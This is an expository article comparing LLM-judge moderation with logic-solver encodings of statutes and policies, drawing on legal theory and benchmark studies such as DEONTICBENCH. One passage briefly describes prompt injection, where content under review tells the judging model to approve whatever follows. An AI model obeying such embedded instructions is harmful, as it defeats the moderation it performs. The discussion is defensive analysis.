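*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named the alternative, in which an LLM judges content against a company's written policy included in its prompt. All eight researchers work at Spotify, which has a lot of content to moderate. The fullest recent defence of this approach is OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which accompanied two freely available models trained for the task. The models were developed from an internal tool that OpenAI uses to check, among other things, the output of its image and video generators.

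OpenAI begins by arguing that an LLM judge can read the policy itself. A traditional classifier learns only from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common. For the swastika poster, the LLM's prompt could include section 86a, the list of exceptions and the court judgments about obvious opposition, including the reasons for clearing one crossed-out swastika and condemning a cartoon. An encoder has to reduce all of that to a statement such as obvious_opposition, which is either true or false.

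An LLM judge can also deal with cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a user wants a picture of a swastika-shaped birthday cake for a comedy sketch about a hapless dictator. The L4 rule above has an exception for teaching but not for comedy, so it prohibits the picture. An LLM judge given the words "art" and "similar purposes" can at least assess whether a comedy sketch falls under them. OpenAI recommends its models where a harm is new or still changing, where the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, and where a company has too few examples to train one.

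Language-model judgment also saves a company labour. According to *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of law a day, and burnout is a serious concern. At that rate, a company that operates in fifty countries would need a sizeable team just to keep up with amendments. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that when the policy is in a prompt, somebody only has to edit a sentence. OpenAI takes advantage of this when it releases a new product, often starting with a strict policy and adjusting it as the company learns what the risks are.

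Supporters also argue that developers can inspect how an LLM judge reaches its verdict. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning first, so a developer can read how the model interpreted the policy. If the reasoning shows a misinterpretation, the developer rewrites the policy passage that caused it.

Finally, models keep getting better, which may help solvers as well as LLM judges. Palla and colleagues trace moderation from keyword filters, which a small change of spelling could defeat, through models that detected sarcasm and coded language, to models that follow written instructions. A company that keeps its rules as ordinary text can give them to the next model on the day it comes out. An and colleagues expect their service to improve too, because better models will translate policies into logic more accurately. Progress weakens the case for solvers only if models become so reliable at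 applying rules that a solver adds nothing.

A larger difficulty is that OpenAI and Spotify mostly discuss policies that a company writes for itself. If a model keeps misreading a company's rule about fake reviews, the company can reword the rule, and it has the final say on what the rule means. It cannot reword section 86a, and any guidance it adds on how to read the section is its own interpretation of German law, much as an encoding would be. Palla and colleagues concede that even for an ordinary policy, the prompt becomes a separate document, and the usual way to find out whether it conveys the policy is to compare the model's verdicts with people's. They also warn that a trivial change, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points, can change the verdicts, and that companies may lose track of who changed a prompt and when.

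*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* concludes that the method is too unstable to use without other safeguards. One reason is *prompt injection*, in which the content under review contains instructions to the model, for instance to approve whatever follows. A solver is immune because it never reads the content. But the model that extracts facts for a solver does read it, so a hybrid screener is only partly protected.

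### A model should find the facts and a solver should apply the rules

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, argue that a verdict takes two different abilities. One is to understand what somebody has written and how it relates to a policy, and the other is to work out what the policy then requires. Language models are good at the first and unreliable at the second, at least where a policy has many discrete conditions. So the three IBM researchers give each job to the tool that does it best. Their system works like this:

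1. A language model reads the policy once and writes an answer set program. It also writes a *schema*, which lists the facts that the program needs.
2. When a query arrives, a language model fills in the schema. It sees the query and the schema, but not the full policy.
3. A program converts the completed schema into logical statements, and a solver derives the possible outcomes.
4. A fixed table translates the result into a decision, such as a baggage fee in dollars.

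The system's appeal comes mostly from the second step. Since the model doesn't see the policy, it can't apply its own reading of it. A user's angry tone, a misleading remark or a long digression can change the verdict only by changing one of the extracted facts. An engineer who finds a wrong verdict can check the completed schema. If it lists a 30-kilo bag as weighing 20, the extraction failed, and if every entry is correct, the encoding is wrong. The system is also cheaper to run on long policies, because it doesn't send the whole text to a model with every query.

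Nair and colleagues don't recommend a solver for everything. They distinguish criteria that rest on knowledge, such as the weight of a bag, from those that rest on belief, such as whether a message is meant to cause harm. When a rule turns on belief, the model that fills in the schema has to make the judgment, and the solver has little left to do. In section 86a, the place of dissemination is closer to a matter of knowledge, while "serves art" is closer to a matter of belief. A solver would combine the two entries correctly even if the second were a random guess.

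An encoder may have to settle questions that the rules leave open. In the researchers' airline example, the policy didn't make clear which of a passenger's bags travelled free, so the solver sometimes found several fees consistent with the rules. The researchers set it to return the lowest. That is a reasonable way to treat a passenger, but doing the same with an ambiguous criminal statute would mean choosing between interpretations of the law.

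*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore gives people a role too: language models translate, formal systems verify and humans adjudicate. It argues that the two simpler routes both fail, because few people know enough law and logic to write statutes directly as code, and letting a model translate ordinary English is unsafe unless something checks the translation. The hope is to build shared libraries of encodings that others can reuse, as programmers reuse software. DAPRECO, an early example, holds 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 *constitutive rules*, which define what counts as what. There are almost twice as many of these definitions as obligations and permissions combined, so anyone who encodes a law on that pattern will spend much of the time deciding what its words cover.

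In practice, this view overlaps a good deal with the case for encoded rules. Amazon's service is a hybrid, and AWS describes the same division of labour, in which the language model handles the conversation and logic handles correctness.

### Encoding a law changes it

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In the passage, reprinted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, Hart distinguishes a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He later called this feature of rules their *open texture*.

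Soni and Kennedy, in *Rules as Code and Large Language Models*, treat this as a problem with English that a more exact language could fix. They point out that Hart attributed the problem to natural languages and did not say the same of computer code, and they suggest that encoding the law might resolve it. They are more cautious about whether anyone can encode modern law on the necessary scale, and they warn that rigid code makes mistakes hard to correct.

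Hart's text doesn't support the hopeful part. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Soni and Kennedy rely on, Hart gives a second reason for open texture that has nothing to do with language. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Hart's example is a toy car with an electric motor. Whoever made the rule had chosen a quiet park over cars and buses, but had never decided whether quiet mattered more than children's play. Since nobody has made that decision, a more precise definition of "vehicle" can't record it.

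An encoder could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart accepts that fixing the meaning like this makes a rule more predictable, but says it also settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them, and sometimes catches things that nobody would have wanted to ban. Adding rules of interpretation doesn't solve this, because they are written in general words too. AI-generated pictures pose a similar problem for Section 86a as the toy car does for the vehicle rule. The section's exception for art is older than image generators, so its drafters did not consider whether a picture that a machine made from a one-line request is art.

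Hart thought that deciding a doubtful case means comparing it with the clear ones and asking whether it is similar enough in the respects that matter. In his view, those respects depend on the purpose of the rule, and the answer is in effect a choice. A language model seems able to make such a comparison, which may favour using one as the judge. But even if it chose well, people could still question its right to choose.

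Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, went further and denied that the words of a rule can settle any case by themselves, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. The best-known example is a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule against vehicles forbids the memorial. If Fuller is right, even the clear cases are clear only because everyone already understands what the rule is for.

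Diver, who writes for the COHUBICOL project, uses these ideas to criticize encoded law. An encoding is one interpretation of a statute, and its author usually has no authority to settle what the statute means. In a constitutional state, the courts settle that after hearing both sides. They give reasons and leave room for a later court to disagree. An encoder does most of the reasoning in advance, assuming that a list of variables will capture everything relevant about any future case. Lawyers say a statute is "always speaking" because judges can apply old words to new circumstances. Diver fears that the coded version is "never listening", meaning that it cannot take account of circumstances the encoder did not foresee.

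Lawyers misread statutes too, but Diver argues that a person who gets a lawyer's letter can see that it contains an opinion and can ask for another. When the opinion is part of a program, the person may see only the result and take it for the law. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that the government runs largely through software. The report found that the system departed from the legislation in places and left officials without informal workarounds, such as letting people submit a claim early, that could have helped those affected.

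Much of Diver's criticism concerns governments. A company that refuses to draw a poster doesn't claim to declare German law, and it has to act on each request long before a court could rule on it. The criticism also applies to an LLM judge, whose verdict is just as much an unauthorised interpretation, though the judge at least works from the words of the statute. Diver doesn't reject all formalisation. Software that finds logical errors in a draft law leaves the law open to argument, and so does a tool that makes clear its answers have no legal authority. For a screener, this suggests telling users that a block rests on the company's reading of the law, letting them contest it, and changing the encoding when a court rules differently.

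Hart leaves room for rules as well. He thinks law could not work unless most cases were plain enough for people to apply the rules to themselves. Fixed rules suit conduct like killing, where the few exceptions that matter are easy to describe. Lawmakers use looser standards, such as a "fair rate" or due care, where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) draws a similar line. It reports that Australian commentators think only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that a provision calling for judgment needs a human decision-maker. It proposes keeping the legal text in force with its ordinary interpretation, and using code for the parts of the law that have been encoded.

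### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Part of this dispute is about authority, and no experiment will resolve it. But each view also depends on claims that researchers can test.

- Can people or models encode a statute faithfully? Encoded rules are of little use otherwise, with or without a model to find the facts. The question is harder to test than it looks. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, points out that researchers usually grade a legal program against answers from somebody who has read the same law. If the grader and the program share a misreading, the program gets full marks.
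- Given the right rules and the right facts, does a solver reach the correct verdict more often than an LLM judge? Nair and colleagues assume that models are still unreliable at this. If the newest ones rarely slip, a solver still offers repeatable verdicts and a proof, but few additional correct answers.
- Does an LLM judge apply the rule in its prompt? The promise of quick updates depends on it. A judge that relies on what it learned in training might go on enforcing the old law after the company has pasted in the amendment.
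- How do the approaches compare on terms such as "art"? Nair and colleagues expect a solver to help little here, and Hart would expect capable lawyers to disagree among themselves. A fair test therefore has to measure how often the lawyers agree before it counts a model's answer as wrong.
- What happens when norms conflict, within one country or between two? An encoder ranks them in advance and applies the same ranking every time. An LLM judge can weigh them afresh in each case, with the risk that it weighs them differently on Tuesday. Sometimes the law may not supply a ranking for either to follow.
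- What does each approach cost in use? An and colleagues report that it took several person-hours to correct the encoding of one airline's refund policy. An LLM judge avoids that work, but OpenAI finds its reasoning models hard to run on everything a platform carries, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content they should check.

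## Can statutes be encoded faithfully?

An encoding is faithful if it gives the verdict the statute requires in every case. It is hard to know what the statute requires because, as Horner and colleagues point out, courts settle this only for provisions that somebody litigates. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by comparing an encoding with one that experts wrote or by running two encodings on the same facts to see whether the verdicts differ.

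### Complaints about telephone companies

Horner and colleagues tested language models on the part of the Australian telecommunications consumer code that deals with complaints. Their pipeline works like this:

1. A model cuts the text into snippets. It splits up any list of more than two items, because a model that encodes a long passage tends to lose details.
2. A model receives one snippet, along with instructions and three worked examples. It names the basic statements, such as complaint, and arranges them into if-then rules.
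3. The same model marks each conclusion as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, and writes out the rules in defeasible deontic logic.
4. The researchers grade the rules.

The grading uses six questions. One concerns the whole snippet: do the rules cover everything in it? The other five apply to each rule in turn and ask whether it is well formed, whether its meaning is right, whether it has the right deontic label, whether its conditions are appropriate, and whether its names are clear and consistent. A rule that fails one of these five automatically fails the ones after it. The score for a snippet is

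```
S = m × (average over its rules of: questions passed ÷ 5)
```

where m is 1 if the rules are complete and 0.5 if they aren't. Suppose a snippet produces one perfect rule and one with an unnecessary condition. The second rule passes three questions out of five, so the average is (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8. If the model has also left something out, the score falls to 0.4.

The measure gives partial credit for some mistakes that would matter in a screener. A rule that turns a permission into an obligation still scores 0.4, although the same mistake in an encoding of section 86a would require the teacher to hand out the swastika worksheet. Horner and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only perfect snippets.

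They then compared the models' rules with an encoding that experts had written for an earlier project. They counted 52 rules for these sections in the expert encoding, though the earlier project's count was 36. In the table, a model's rule matches an expert's rule only if the conditions and conclusion both have the same meaning.

| Configuration | Rules written | Rules that match | Share of written rules that match | Share of the 52 expert rules found |
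|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with extra training | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1, names first, then rules | 44 | 27 | 61% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all snippets at once | 31 | 23 | 74% | 44% |

The best configuration, a version of GPT-4o trained on 44 other snippets from the expert encoding, missed 16 of the 52 expert rules. One pass through those snippets helped, but further passes made the results worse. Models that received all the snippets at once often merged facts that belonged in separate rules. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

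Some mismatches aren't mistakes. Each expert rule can match only one rule from the model, so a model that divides three expert rules into six loses marks for the extra three. One clause requires a company to explain to two groups of customers how it prioritises complaints: those who are unhappy with the timetable and those who ask for urgent treatment. The experts had encoded only the first group, so when some models encoded both, the comparison counted the additional rules as errors.

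Every deontic label in the experiments was correct, and so were most of the conclusions. The experts had also encoded the conclusions of 41 of the best configuration's 45 rules, but with different conditions for five of them.

Inconsistent names caused more trouble. The models often gave one thing several names, and a solver treats names such as resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days as unrelated statements. In one configuration, o4-mini used 96 names where the experts had used 69. One clause of the code lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models wrote a suitable condition for this, but nothing in their encodings of the other clauses could make it true, so the permission never applied. Someone reading the rules one by one would see nothing wrong. When the researchers gave the models a list of names from earlier snippets, the models reused them,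 but often in the wrong places.

The study also left out the superiority relation, because these sections rarely need one. The encoding of section 86a above does depend on one, so the results are weak evidence about statutes with many exceptions.

### Experienced coders disagree too

A mismatch with one expert's encoding is less worrying because experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment from *Encoding Legislation* (Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley, 2024) in which three experienced coders wrote the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. The coders first worked independently, then agreed on a common set of terms and independently wrote the rules again.

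| Agreement between coders | No common terms | Common terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

Almost none of the coders' rules meant the same thing when the coders worked without common terms. Common terms helped a great deal, but about half of the rules or more still differed in meaning.

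At 69%, the best language models appear to agree with an expert more than experts agree with each other, but the two studies used different texts and measures. One of those models had also trained on the expert encoding it was compared with, so, unlike the Australian coders, it had a chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote it.

Comparing rules also exaggerates disagreement. One coder might write the German ban as a single rule about swastikas in Germany. Another might write one rule that makes a swastika a banned symbol and a second that forbids banned symbols in Germany. Neither of the second coder's rules matches the first coder's, but the two encodings produce the same result for every swastika poster. Cristani and colleagues instead test people's encodings on example scenarios. This is closer to what a screener needs, but it covers only the scenarios someone thought of.

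### Letting a solver find the disagreements

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law, including the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule on unfair contract terms and the list of prohibited practices in the AI Act. Each encoding is a tree with yes-or-no conditions at the bottom, which "and", "or" and "not" combine into a single verdict, such as "the AI practice is prohibited". The trees have no defeasible rules (rules that other rules can override), so an exception is a condition with a "not" in front of it. A solver can search every combination of facts in such a tree.

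They explain the method with an invented law. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The law lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has asked for erasure, without making clear whether one is enough. Write b for the legal basis, p for the expired period, e for the request, and ∨ for "or". Two coders might then produce

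```
A:  may_keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
B:  may_keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)
```

The solver looks for facts on which A and B give different answers, which happens when there is a legal basis and exactly one of the two grounds applies. This gives two *edge cases*, which are minimal sets of conditions that force a disagreement: b and p without e, and b and e without p. A language model then turns each edge case into a story for a lawyer. In one, a hospital holds a patient's records on a legal basis, the retention period ran out last month, and the patient has made no request. The hospital may still keep the records under B but not under A.

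Real encodings rarely use the same conditions. One may have a single condition for an erasure request, while another lists the ways of making one. So a language model matches the conditions that mean the same thing before the solver starts. The solver then compares the two trees only down to the deepest conditions they share. *Coverage* measures how much of the two trees it compares. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the matching because it was the only one of three candidates that stayed consistent over repeated runs on all three test provisions. They still noticed some conditions that it should have matched but didn't.

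Comparing the nine encodings of each of ten provisions gives 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs with coverage below 0.4 because 89% of them agreed completely, mostly for lack of anything to disagree about. That left 304 pairs. In about half of these, both encodings gave the same verdict on every possible set of facts. In the rest, they disagreed on between 1 and 58,283 edge cases.

How much two encodings had in common barely predicted how often they disagreed. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of edge cases was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Replacing one "or" with "and" can change the verdict in thousands of situations while leaving the trees almost identical, so a reviewer can't tell whether two encodings will behave alike from how similar they look.

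Most of the edge cases behind these large counts are small variations on a few underlying disagreements in each pair. Grouping them by where the disagreement starts, and keeping at most 25 per provision, left 148 scenarios for all ten provisions, or about 15 each. The counts also don't show how often the facts occur, and a screener might see one edge case every day but never see any of 50,000 others.

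In pairwise comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings differed from the other model's 71% of the time, and Qwen 3.5's did so 32% of the time. Vernie and Grabmair warn against using these rates to rank the models' quality, since a model that disagrees with the others may be the only one that is right.

### Software that sorts people by race

One of the 148 scenarios comes from Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or certain other characteristics. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

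In the scenario, a company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers people's race from the shape of their faces. Nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Eight of the nine encodings contained the relevant fork. The four by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit the system, while the four by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 don't.

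The split comes down to one logical operator. Let sorts mean that the system sorts people by race, dataset that it labels or filters lawfully acquired data, and police that it is for law enforcement. In simplified form, the two readings are

```
Both needed:    prohibited = sorts ∧ ¬(dataset ∧ police)
Either enough:  prohibited = sorts ∧ ¬(dataset ∨ police)
```

For SecureBio, `sorts` and `police` are true and `dataset` is false. On the first reading, the exception requires both `police` and `dataset`, so it doesn't apply and the system is prohibited. On the second reading, `police` alone is enough for the exception to apply.

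Lawyers disagree about this clause too. According to Vernie and Grabmair, law enforcement is one illustration of a single exception in the European Commission's guidelines, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading. The Commission's approach may fit neither formula. If law enforcement is only an illustration, the dataset condition alone might define the exception, which would give a third encoding, sorts ∧ ¬dataset. The table compares the three.

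| A system that sorts people by race | Both needed | Either enough | Only the dataset condition counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use, no lawful dataset (SecureBio) | Banned | Not banned | Banned |
| An archive labels lawfully acquired photos | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Police label lawfully acquired photos | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Neither condition holds | Banned | Banned | Banned |

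The first reading would ban the archive in the second row, even though the Act exempts "any" labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. A lawyer who saw only the SecureBio story might choose that reading for its result on the police, without realizing that it also bans the archive. So it helps to show a reviewer every edge case that follows from a disputed operator, even if the cases look like variants of one dispute.

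### Errors that all the encodings share

The method can't find a mistake that every encoding contains, because the solver only detects differences between encodings. A verdict is either yes or no, so when two encodings disagree, one is right and the other is wrong.

More encodings may not solve this, because different models can make the same error. If errors were independent and each of nine models had a one-in-five chance of misreading a clause, all nine would misread it about once in two million times (0.2⁹). But language models learn from much the same text, and Vernie and Grabmair gave all nine only the wording of the provision, without guidelines or court decisions. Nine models given only the wording of section 86a might all leave out the courts' exception for obvious opposition. All nine encodings would then ban the punks' crossed-out swastikas, and the solver would report perfect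 agreement.

Vernie and Grabmair found a shared mistake in encodings of the rule on unfair contract terms, which applies to terms that the parties have "not individually negotiated". In one scenario, a gym manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The new member can't change it, and the manager can't prove that they negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's encoding treats a term as not negotiated only if the business drafted it in advance and also fails to prove negotiation. The manager didn't draft this clause in advance, so the encoding doesn't classify it as unfair. GLM-5.1's encoding requires only one of the two conditions, so it classifies the clause as unfair.

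The researchers agree with GLM-5.1's verdict here, because the rule about proof protects the consumer and isn't an extra requirement. But both encodings treat advance drafting as part of the definition. In the directive, it is one situation in which a term always counts as not negotiated, and there can be others. GLM-5.1's encoding reached the right verdict through its other condition, so a lawyer who checked only the verdict would have approved the encoding.

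### Dutch permits and the choice of terms

Encoded rules that a government already uses provide another standard of comparison. People use the Dutch *Omgevingsloket* website to check whether they need a permit for an activity such as putting up a wind turbine. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 try to recreate 95 of the site's decision models from the legal text.

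The model for wind turbines uses four questions to determine whether the owner must notify the authorities. The owner must do so if the turbine generates electricity and has a rotor more than two metres across, unless it belongs to a wind farm of three or more turbines or stands in the North Sea. The 95 models contain an average of 66 rules each, though about 90% of the rules have only one condition.

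Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text in four forms: alone, with labels for who does what to whom, with the official model's list of questions and possible answers, and with both. Each form was run five times per official model, for 1,900 attempts in total. The labels helped only modestly, while the list made the results 37–54% more similar in structure to the official models.

Graus then ran the generated models on prepared test scenarios, and on average they gave the official answer in 51–53% of them. That is poor for the models with yes-or-no answers, where random guessing would be right about half the time, but better than chance for those that choose between several outcomes, such as "exempt" and "permit required". The figure probably understates what is possible now, because Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning and newer language models have since overtaken it. Like Vernie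 and Grabmair, Graus found that an encoding can closely resemble the official one and still give different answers.

The official list of questions helped because it contains much of the interpretation. Whoever wrote it had already decided that the rotor's diameter matters and the turbine's height doesn't. The Australian coders also agreed much more often once they shared a vocabulary. Horner and colleagues split the work between one model that picked the terms and another that wrote the rules. Changing the second model made little difference, and they concluded that most of the errors came from the choice of terms.

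Work on the GDPR supports the same conclusion. Vernie and Grabmair describe *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and others, 2026), in which language-model agents wrote rules with conditions and exceptions, and a panel of other agents and human reviewers checked them. Most failures came from choices about what to abstract from the text, and few were errors of logic. A Digital Government Hub report on benefit rules in seven US states is more encouraging about what models can extract, but the models there also rely on expert knowledge from policy documents.

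The AI Act case, where the models chose similar terms but differed over an operator, is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Vernie and Grabmair's method is better at finding differences in operators than in definitions. The method ignores anything below the conditions that two encodings share, so it would miss it if one model defined "law enforcement" more broadly than another.

This suggests that a company's lawyer's time is best spent on the list of terms, before anybody writes a rule. For section 86a, the lawyer would decide whether "teaching" covers a parent at home and whether "disseminate" covers a chatbot that sends one picture to one user.

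### Does disagreement help?

The AI Act scenario is good evidence that encoding a law early reveals its problems before they cause disputes. An LLM judge assessing SecureBio's product would also have to use one reading of the law, and nobody might notice that other readings were possible.

The argument is weaker for the gym scenario. Vernie and Grabmair trace that disagreement to a mistake in Kimi K2.5's encoding, so it doesn't show that the directive is ambiguous. They don't count how many of the 148 scenarios reflect real ambiguity and how many bad encoding, and a lawyer has to check each one to find out. The Copyright Act experiment has a similar problem. If 97% of the coders' rules differ in meaning, many of the differences must come from the coders' habits.

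Finding an ambiguity also doesn't resolve it. The company could pick one reading of Article 5, or it could keep both encodings, clear or block an output when they agree, and send it to a lawyer when they differ. Under the second approach, SecureBio's system would go to a lawyer, while a system that neither condition exempts would stay blocked. How much work this leaves for lawyers depends on how often real outputs fall into an edge case, which Vernie and Grabmair did not measure. Agreement between the encodings would be only modest evidence that the verdict is right, because they share errors.

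### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Human corrections made Amazon's encodings more accurate, and all of these researchers want people to check what the models write. How many errors reviewers catch depends on what they look at.

A lawyer who reads the encoded rules can spot a missing exception or a misleading name, but both the Dutch and the EU comparisons found that reading is a poor way to predict what an encoding will do. Reading can also make an encoding seem better than it is. In an earlier study by Janatian and others, which Graus cites, evaluators rated 60% of GPT-4's encodings as equal to or better than ones people had written. That study didn't use the Dutch models, so its results aren't directly comparable with the Dutch ones, but running an encoding is a harder test than reading it.

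A wrong operator is easier to spot in a concrete scenario than in a formula. Few people would notice the difference between ¬(dataset ∧ police) and ¬(dataset ∨ police), but any lawyer can say whether SecureBio's product ought to be legal. A program can also do some of the checking, for example by listing every condition that neither a user nor another rule can make true. That list would have revealed that the permission to close complaints never applied.

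Scenario review also has gaps. The limit of 25 edge cases per provision removes those with the most conditions first, so reviewers are least likely to see the complicated combinations. A language model writes the stories, and Vernie and Grabmair didn't test whether each story matches the solver's edge case. If it doesn't, the lawyer judges a different case from the one the solver found.

None of this catches an error shared by the encodings and the reviewer, which is the problem Bae raised about graders who have read the same law. Court decisions can partly help, because judges reached them without seeing the encoding. For section 86a, a company could turn the decided cases into tests. The encoding must allow the punks' crossed-out swastikas but not the soldier with the swastika armband in the mirror. An encoding that leaves out obvious opposition fails the first test, even if many models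 agreed on it. The company can rerun the tests after every change to the rules. Newer provisions may have few decided cases, and the dispute over Article 5 of the AI Act is still between guidelines and commentators.

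## Does a solver decide more accurately than an LLM judge?

Whether a solver decides more accurately than an LLM judge depends a good deal on how the rules are encoded. In some systems, a language model writes a new program for each case and discards it after running it. In others, someone encodes the rules once, corrects the encoding and reuses it for every later case. Single-use programs have a mixed record against LLM judges, and reused encodings have a better one, though some of their gains in accuracy are smaller than they look.

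Nearly all the tests measure whether an answer about a rule, such as the amount of a tax bill, is correct. They are better evidence about checking an airline chatbot's answers on refunds than about judging whether a swastika poster is legal.

### A new program for every case

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which a model receives some rules and a question about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law or immigration appeals. In one task, a business-class passenger with a $186 ticket checks four heavy bags, two of which are exempt from the basic bag fee. The reference program finds the correct total, $1,166, by trying every choice of the two exempt bags.

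Each model tackled the tasks in three ways. It answered directly, or it wrote a Prolog program that encoded both the rules and the facts, or it did the same after seeing worked examples. The researchers report results only for a "hard" subset of each group. These are the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.1:

| Hard cases | Number of cases | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
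| Tax bills | 35 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Claims about tax law, true or false | 30 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals, accepted or dismissed | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 78 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The first two rows give the percentage of answers within a dollar of the right amount. The other three give the *macro-F1*, which is the average of two scores, one for each possible answer. The score for "yes" is

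```
F1(yes) = 2 × correct yes ÷ (2 × correct yes + wrong yes + missed yes)
```

and the score for "no" works the same way. If yes and no are equally common, a coin flip scores about 50.

Prolog improved GPT-5.1's accuracy on amounts of money and housing law, but reduced it on the tax claims and the appeals. All eight general-purpose models scored higher on housing law with Prolog, and seven of the eight scored highest on the tax claims when they answered directly.

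Worked examples raised accuracy on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8% for OpenAI's o3 and from 5.7% to 85.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every baggage case falls under the same airline policy, so a worked example already contains much of the encoding the model needs. These two results may therefore be early evidence for reusing an encoding.

### Why the hard cases are hard to interpret

To pick the hard cases, the researchers had three models (o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each write two Prolog programs for every task. A task became a candidate if at least one of the six programs failed, and people then removed the noisy and ambiguous ones. This biases the comparison against Prolog, because it excludes any case that models get wrong when answering directly but that all six programs solved. A smaller bias favors Prolog, because the researchers discarded any task for which a model couldn't produce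 a working reference program in two attempts.

The scoring also penalizes Prolog when a program crashes or runs out of time. Dou and colleagues call this an abstention and score it as if the model had given the wrong answer. They report that Prolog produces more abstentions, while direct answers produce more confident mistakes. A screener can refer a case to a person when a program crashes, but a confident mistake doesn't trigger a referral. Still, most of the errors across the benchmark were wrong answers from programs that ran.

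The margins are wide because there are so few cases. On the tax claims, the 95% interval for GPT-5.1 runs from about 35 to 72 when it answers directly and from 14 to 46 when it writes Prolog with examples, so the two overlap. The intervals for housing law, 11 to 27 and 36 to 58, do not overlap.

The housing result is statistically the clearest in the table, but it is strange. A model that scores 18 on yes-or-no questions disagrees with the answer key far more often than it would by guessing, and Prolog only raises its score to chance level. The gain could come from better reasoning, or writing Prolog could have made a consistent disagreement more random.

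One of the benchmark's housing examples, on whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, suggests how such a disagreement might arise. The statutes provided give jurisdiction to district courts, municipal courts and a Detroit court, and make the municipal court a proper place to start where no district court operates. The answer key gives "yes", but a careful reader could well answer "no", since the district court is the normal venue. The reference program returns "yes" if it finds any Michigan statute that gives municipal courts jurisdiction over evictions, which is a cruder test than most lawyers would apply.

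Dou and colleagues also compared the failed programs with the reference programs in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong every time. In housing law, 97% of the failures with worked examples came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax bills, the most common fault was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status. In the baggage cases, every failure with worked examples was numerical, as were three-quarters of those without. A solver doesn't make arithmetic errors, but it will carry out a wrong calculation if the program specifies one.

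### Letting the model search the statute

A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), dropped Prolog and tried to improve the LLM's own reading of the statute. The model uses ordinary search commands to look things up in a file of the statute, and it can run short Python programs to do the arithmetic. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax bills rose from 30% to 60% with the better of the two main toolkits, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%.

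Most open models got worse on the tax bills, with Qwen3.5-35B falling from 34% to 11%. Some of the decline has little to do with reasoning, because each attempt had a ten-minute limit and about a quarter of the open models' attempts with that toolkit ran out of time. The largest Qwen3.5 model improved from 53% to 77%, the highest score on the tax bills in the study.

The follow-up also reports new scores for direct answers, and some of them are very different from the old ones.

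| GPT-5.1 on the hard cases | Tax bills | Baggage fees | Tax claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, direct answer | 15.9 | 28.4 | 54.0 |
| Original paper, better of the two Prolog scores | 44.0 | 52.3 | 28.7 |
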